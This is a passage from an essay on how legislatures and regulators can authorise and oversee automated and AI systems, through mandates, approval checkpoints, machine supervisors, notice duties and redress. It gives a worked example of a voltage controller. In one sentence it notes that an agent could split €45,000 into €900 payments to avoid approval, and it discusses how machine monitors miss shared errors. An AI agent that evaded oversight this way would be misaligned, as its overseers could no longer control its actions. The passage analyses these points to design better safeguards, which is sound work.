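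The loss of political control is the hardest of these to notice. Meijer and colleagues point out that developers often make political decisions without realising it when they turn a vague legal requirement into code. They want officials to learn to recognise such decisions and refer them to politicians.

Their examples are mostly decisions about individual people, such as estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. The responses all apply before or after a decision, so none would stop a system while it is doing harm. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer conclude that there is "no silver bullet" and that governments need many institutions at once. That seems right, because each response has different weaknesses.

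### Standing mandates

A standing mandate has to state what a system is for, what it may not do and when its authority ends. It also has to rank the system's aims, because they conflict. If parliament requires a payment filter to stop fraud and to let honest payments through, but does not say which matters more, the filter's designers will decide.

Limits can apply to actions or to results. A rule that the filter may never block a pension payment limits its actions, and the software can check for compliance before it acts. A rule that the filter may stop no more than 1,000 honest payments a day limits results, but the operator may not learn for weeks which payments were honest. Limits on actions are therefore easier to enforce in a fast system, although they may not cover what the public cares about.

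With an expiry date, the operator's supporters need a majority to continue the mandate, instead of critics needing one to end it. But renewals take up the legislature's time. If a country had 200 such systems on five-year mandates, a committee would have to consider 40 renewals a year, or about one every six working days. It would probably approve many of them with little scrutiny. Longer mandates for systems with good records would reduce the workload, but they would also give those systems more time to deteriorate unnoticed.

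### Asking the public

A legislature can consult the public before it ranks the aims. One method is a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and then make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The assembly could not change the law, so its influence depended on parliament's decision to hold the vote.

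Similar exercises for AI models have had less force. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results but was not obliged to use them in its products.

Small assemblies can also miss the people with most at stake. If 1% of the population depends on medical equipment at home, an assembly of 100 people drawn purely by lot has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, but someone then has to decide which groups qualify.

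In *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public sector*, Prien writes that the political scientists Georg Wenzelburger and Pascal König want to involve stakeholders in both the decision to adopt a system and its design. They argue that the traditional basis for the legitimacy of administrative decisions no longer suffices, because officials can now obtain particular outcomes by adjusting a system's settings beforehand. Their model relies on critical civic groups, journalists and a public that understands algorithms. Where these are weak, the companies with the most to gain are likely to dominate the consultation.

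Making an assembly's recommendations binding would create a different problem, because voters cannot remove people whom organisers chose by lot. A reasonable compromise is to require the legislature to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects.

### Approval only at irreversible steps

An operator can ask for human approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo. Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this for AI agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as deleting data or making payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route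 twice as long as the median.

IMDA also advises organisations to give each agent an identity traceable to a person or department, and only the tools it needs. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. By the same principle, a ministry cannot give software a power that parliament never gave the ministry.

The number of reviewers needed to approve irreversible actions depends on how many actions count as irreversible. If agents take 100,000 actions a day and 1% need approval at two minutes each, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, which is work for about four full-time reviewers. If 10% need approval, the organisation needs more than 40. The organisation therefore has a reason to define "irreversible" narrowly.

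Reviewing each action separately can also miss harm. If only payments above €1,000 need approval, an agent can send 50 payments of €900 and move €45,000 without approval. An agent that copies private data changes nothing in the database, but nobody can reverse the disclosure.

IMDA recognises that reviewers tend to trust a system that usually works, so it recommends training them and auditing their approvals. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May suggested monitoring how often reviewers override agents and how fast they respond. Monitoring response times would have exposed the physicians who reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. An organisation could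 test the reviewer by planting 20 requests it knows to be wrong. If the reviewer catches only eight, the low override rate is not good evidence that the agent works well.

None of this amounts to public authorisation. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as guidance for organisations. Each organisation chooses its own checkpoints and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, even if outsiders bear it.

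### Automatic limits and machine supervisors

Some irreversible steps cannot wait for approval, so other machines have to enforce the limits, as trading halts do on stock exchanges. For AI agents, IMDA suggests alerts when an agent crosses a set threshold, statistical tests for unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents. A serious alert could stop the agent until a person reviews it.

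A machine that supervises another helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and its supervisor misses 1% of these. One action in a million then causes harm. But if both use similar models and the supervisor misses half of the harmful actions, the rate is one in 20,000.

False alarms are the main drawback. Of this agent's million actions a day, 100 would be harmful, and the better supervisor would catch 99 of them. If the supervisor also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless actions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so roughly nine in ten alerts would be mistaken. Staff who see that many false alarms every day may start to dismiss the alerts.

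The supervisor also exercises power. A program that can freeze a payment filter can stop a country's payments, so somebody has to authorise it too. Adding a third machine to watch the second doesn't solve this, because the third would also need authorisation. The chain of oversight has to end with people, who can do this job because they approve the supervisor's rules and not its individual actions.

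A supervisor that can only stop things needs little authority over an agent writing a report, but one that switched off a collision-avoidance system could cause a crash. The mandate should therefore specify what counts as a safe state. The supervisor's operator should also be independent of the operator of the system being supervised, or one company will authorise both the machine and the check on it.

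### Notifying legislatures within 72 hours

A legislature cannot judge how a mandate was used unless someone reports that use to it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a duty to notify legislatures about offensive cyber systems that act without human approval of each attack. The duty covers systems that could affect civilian infrastructure and exempts purely defensive tools.

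After authorising a deployment, a government would have 72 hours to inform a committee with access to secret material. The government would have to confirm that it had established who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed whether the operation was proportionate. It would also have to identify the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee would later publish a redacted finding.

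A written notice is easy to fake, so the committee could also privately question the staff who carried out the internal review. Malik and colleagues expect that a government would find it harder to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions than to accept the political damage from not notifying the committee at all. They know of no direct test of this idea.

They examined six oversight bodies to see whether any could receive such a notice under existing law.

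| Body | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | It can consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| US congressional intelligence committees | None for covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules |
| India's Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to secret briefings |
| Germany's parliamentary control panel | It oversees the intelligence services but not the military's cyber forces |
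| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Australia's Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |

At most one of the six, the American committees, could lawfully receive the notice, and only for some operations. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a bargain in which governments shared secrets with legislators on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress. Legal access to secrets in general is therefore weak evidence of access to a particular operation.

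The American rules are also inconsistent. Congress must receive written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person, but it gets a quarterly briefing on offensive military cyber operations.

Canadian law offers a model for reform. A minister can block a review of an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would keep this arrangement and also require notice at the time of authorisation. They tie the duty to authorisation because a government could otherwise avoid giving notice by never completing its internal review.

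The legal analysis is more convincing than the historical evidence. Malik and colleagues discuss three operations that no legislature reviewed beforehand, but they attribute NotPetya to Russia and Volt Typhoon to China, where an independent committee is hard to imagine. That leaves Stuxnet, which they attribute to the United States and Israel. They also scored the six bodies themselves. Three runs of a language model gave the same count of one, but they acknowledge that this does not replace checking by another person.

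Notice within 72 hours would not prevent much harm, since a self-spreading program could do its damage well before then. Even a committee that learned of a reckless operation in time could not veto it and might be unable to tell the public. Civilian infrastructure should be easier to oversee because there are fewer secrets to protect, so a parliament could require notice of dangerous failures without renegotiating its access to intelligence.

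### The scrutable state

Governments also need to know when a system has changed so much that its old authorisation no longer fits. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) addresses this problem for American agencies, which have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

Caputo argues that agencies have long faced a "capability-accountability trap". They need expertise to govern complex technology, but the more complex their work becomes, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to oversee. Lawmakers and judges responded by requiring records, reasons and disclosure, but these requirements accumulated until they too made government harder to understand. He wants a "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

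He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in administrative actions, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would define when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, which would require the agency to follow a new public procedure. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, rather than to expertise as such.

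The trigger would be easy to evade if it compared each version only with the one before. If ten updates each raise the number of refused claims by 2%, the number rises by about 22% in total, though no single update looks important. Agencies should compare each version with the last one that went through a public procedure.

Deferring to audits has a similar weakness, because whoever writes the audit standard decides what courts will overlook. An audit that tested only whether Robodebt's software averaged income correctly would have passed it. The standard also has to cover whether the law permits the rule the software applies.

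Caputo also hopes that courts and legislators will use AI to examine long technical records at little cost. This could help people who cannot afford experts. But if overseers use the same kind of model as the agency, they may miss the same errors, as can happen when one machine supervises another.

### Inquiries, second looks and compensation

An independent inquiry can correct a rule for the future, but it needs records. The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout had trouble getting them, so a mandate should require operators to keep logs and give them to investigators.

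People affected by a decision usually need a remedy sooner. Meijer and colleagues want the law to guarantee that a human can reconsider an algorithm's decision, because they think the standard objection and appeal procedures do not ensure a just result in each case. This is close to what Abiri calls contestation. The filter stops honest payments from 1,000 customers each day. If all of them asked for a review, and each review took 15 minutes, the company would need about 31 reviewers.

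Reviewing decisions only on request does not help people who never ask, as happened under Robodebt. A mandate could therefore require the operator to suspend a rule or defend it before the regulator after, say, 20 successful challenges on the same ground. If the regulator rejects the rule, the operator would have to reopen every similar case.

Reconsidering a decision to cut power cannot undo the outage, so some harms call for compensation. Automatic payments spare people from having to file claims. At €20 per household for each hour, cutting off 50,000 homes for three hours would cost a grid operator €3 million. But if the regulator lets the operator add this to bills, customers will fund their own compensation. A rich operator may also treat the payment as the price of breaking its mandate, which is a reason to keep revocation available as well.

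### A mandate for a voltage controller

Suppose a country wants an automatic controller to keep the voltage on its 400 kV grid within safe limits. The controller's mandate might contain these clauses.

| Clause | Content | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powers | The controller may switch reactors and tell generators to absorb or supply reactive power. It may cut off customers only under clause 5. | Elected body |
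| 2. Ranked aims | Prevent injury, then a collapse of the grid, then local power cuts, then unnecessary cost. | Elected body |
| 3. Voltage limits | Keep the voltage between 380 and 420 kV. | Engineers for what equipment can withstand, elected body for how much safety margin to buy |
| 4. Response | Connect a nearby reactor when the voltage stays above 415 kV for half a second. | Engineers |
| 5. Power cuts | Cut off customers only when low voltage threatens a wider collapse, in a published rotation that exempts hospitals. | Elected body for the rotation, engineers for the conditions |
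| 6. Automatic stop | If sensors disagree by more than 3 kV, hand over to a separate backup controller and alert staff. | Engineers |
| 7. Changes | The operator may adjust clause 4 within a tested range. Other changes need approval from whoever set the clause. | Elected body |
| 8. Records and notice | Log every action, and report any power cut to the regulator and a parliamentary committee within 72 hours. | Elected body for the duty, engineers for the format |
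| 9. Redress | Pay customers automatically for power cuts, and let them challenge their place in the rotation. | Elected body |
| 10. Expiry | The mandate ends after five years unless parliament renews it. The operator must test the backup every year. | Elected body for the term, engineers for the test |

Clause 5 mentions only low voltage because cutting off customers during the Iberian blackout pushed the voltage even higher. Elected bodies may choose who loses power first, but they need engineers to tell them when a power cut would help.

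The ranking in clause 2 cannot be absolute. If preventing a collapse always came before avoiding local power cuts, the controller would have to cut off 50,000 homes to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. It needs a threshold. Let *p* be the chance of a collapse without the cut, *N* the number of homes a collapse would affect, *n* the number the controller would cut off, and *k* how much worse a collapse is for each home than a local cut. If the cut would certainly prevent the collapse, it is worth making when

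*p* > *n* / (*kN*)

Cutting off 50,000 homes to protect 10 million from a grid collapse does less expected harm than waiting if the probability of collapse, *p*, is above 0.5%. This threshold assumes that both kinds of power cut are equally bad for each home. If a collapse is four times as bad because it lasts longer (*k* = 4), the threshold falls to 0.125%. Engineers can estimate *p*, but choosing *k* means deciding how much to ask of a few people for the sake of everyone else. Parliament should therefore set *k*, and the operator should publish it.

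Technical clauses can also hide value choices. Lengthening the delay in clause 4 from half a second to five might reduce wear on the reactors, but it would leave the voltage high for longer. More small solar plants might then disconnect, and their owners would lose income. Engineers should still choose the delay, provided they report who gains and who loses from it.

### When society depends on the system

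Critics could object that clause 10 means little in practice, because the power to revoke could become as unusable as it was for the payment filter. After ten years the operator may have no staff who can control voltage without the machine, so parliament would always renew the mandate.

Training helps with part of this problem. IMDA warns that people may lose basic operational knowledge when agents take over entry-level work, and Baker McKenzie reports that the May update mentioned the danger of being unable to run critical processes by hand when agents fail. But skilled staff would not be enough here, because Spain's operators had only 78 seconds. The fallback has to be another automatic controller or a more cautious way of running the grid, such as paying more conventional power stations to stay on.

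Parliament should know what revoking the controller's authority would cost before it needs to do so. If replacing the controller takes 90 days and cautious operation in the meantime costs an extra €2 million a day, revocation costs €180 million. The operator could report this figure at each renewal. If it has risen to €2 billion after five years, parliament is losing its power to revoke, but it can still demand a second supplier or a better backup.

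Revocation can also leave the machine running. Parliament could give the controller to a different operator, return to an earlier version or take away its power to cut off customers. This works only if the law gives the public body access to the software and its documentation, because if only the supplier understands the controller, replacing the supplier is almost as hard as replacing the controller.

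The objection remains strong against a system with no workable fallback. Approving such a system is in effect a permanent decision, even if the mandate has an expiry date, so it should require broader consent than an ordinary mandate.

### When the rule itself is dangerous

The other objection is that consultation takes time, and a fast system can keep repeating a mistake while the consultation runs. Caputo describes a recent American revision of the limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Spain took even longer to revise its voltage rules.

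A mandate can deal with this by giving the regulator emergency powers to suspend or change any clause immediately for up to 90 days. The regulator would have to publish its reasons and get parliament's approval for any extension. Without the approval requirement, it could renew temporary rules indefinitely without consulting anyone.

Connecting reactors sooner protects against high voltage but makes low voltage more likely. The approach of many safety rules, which make limits easy to tighten and hard to loosen, would therefore not work well here. Before the controller uses an emergency change, the regulator should have to test it in a simulation and have an independent engineer check the result.

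Emergency powers are useful only once somebody knows that the rule is dangerous. Suppose a bad setting wrongly cuts power to one neighbourhood a week. If people take four weeks to notice the pattern and three years to change the rule, about 160 neighbourhoods lose power. If an emergency change takes two weeks instead of three years, six do. Four of those six cuts happen before anyone notices the pattern, so further improvement would have to come mainly from better monitoring.
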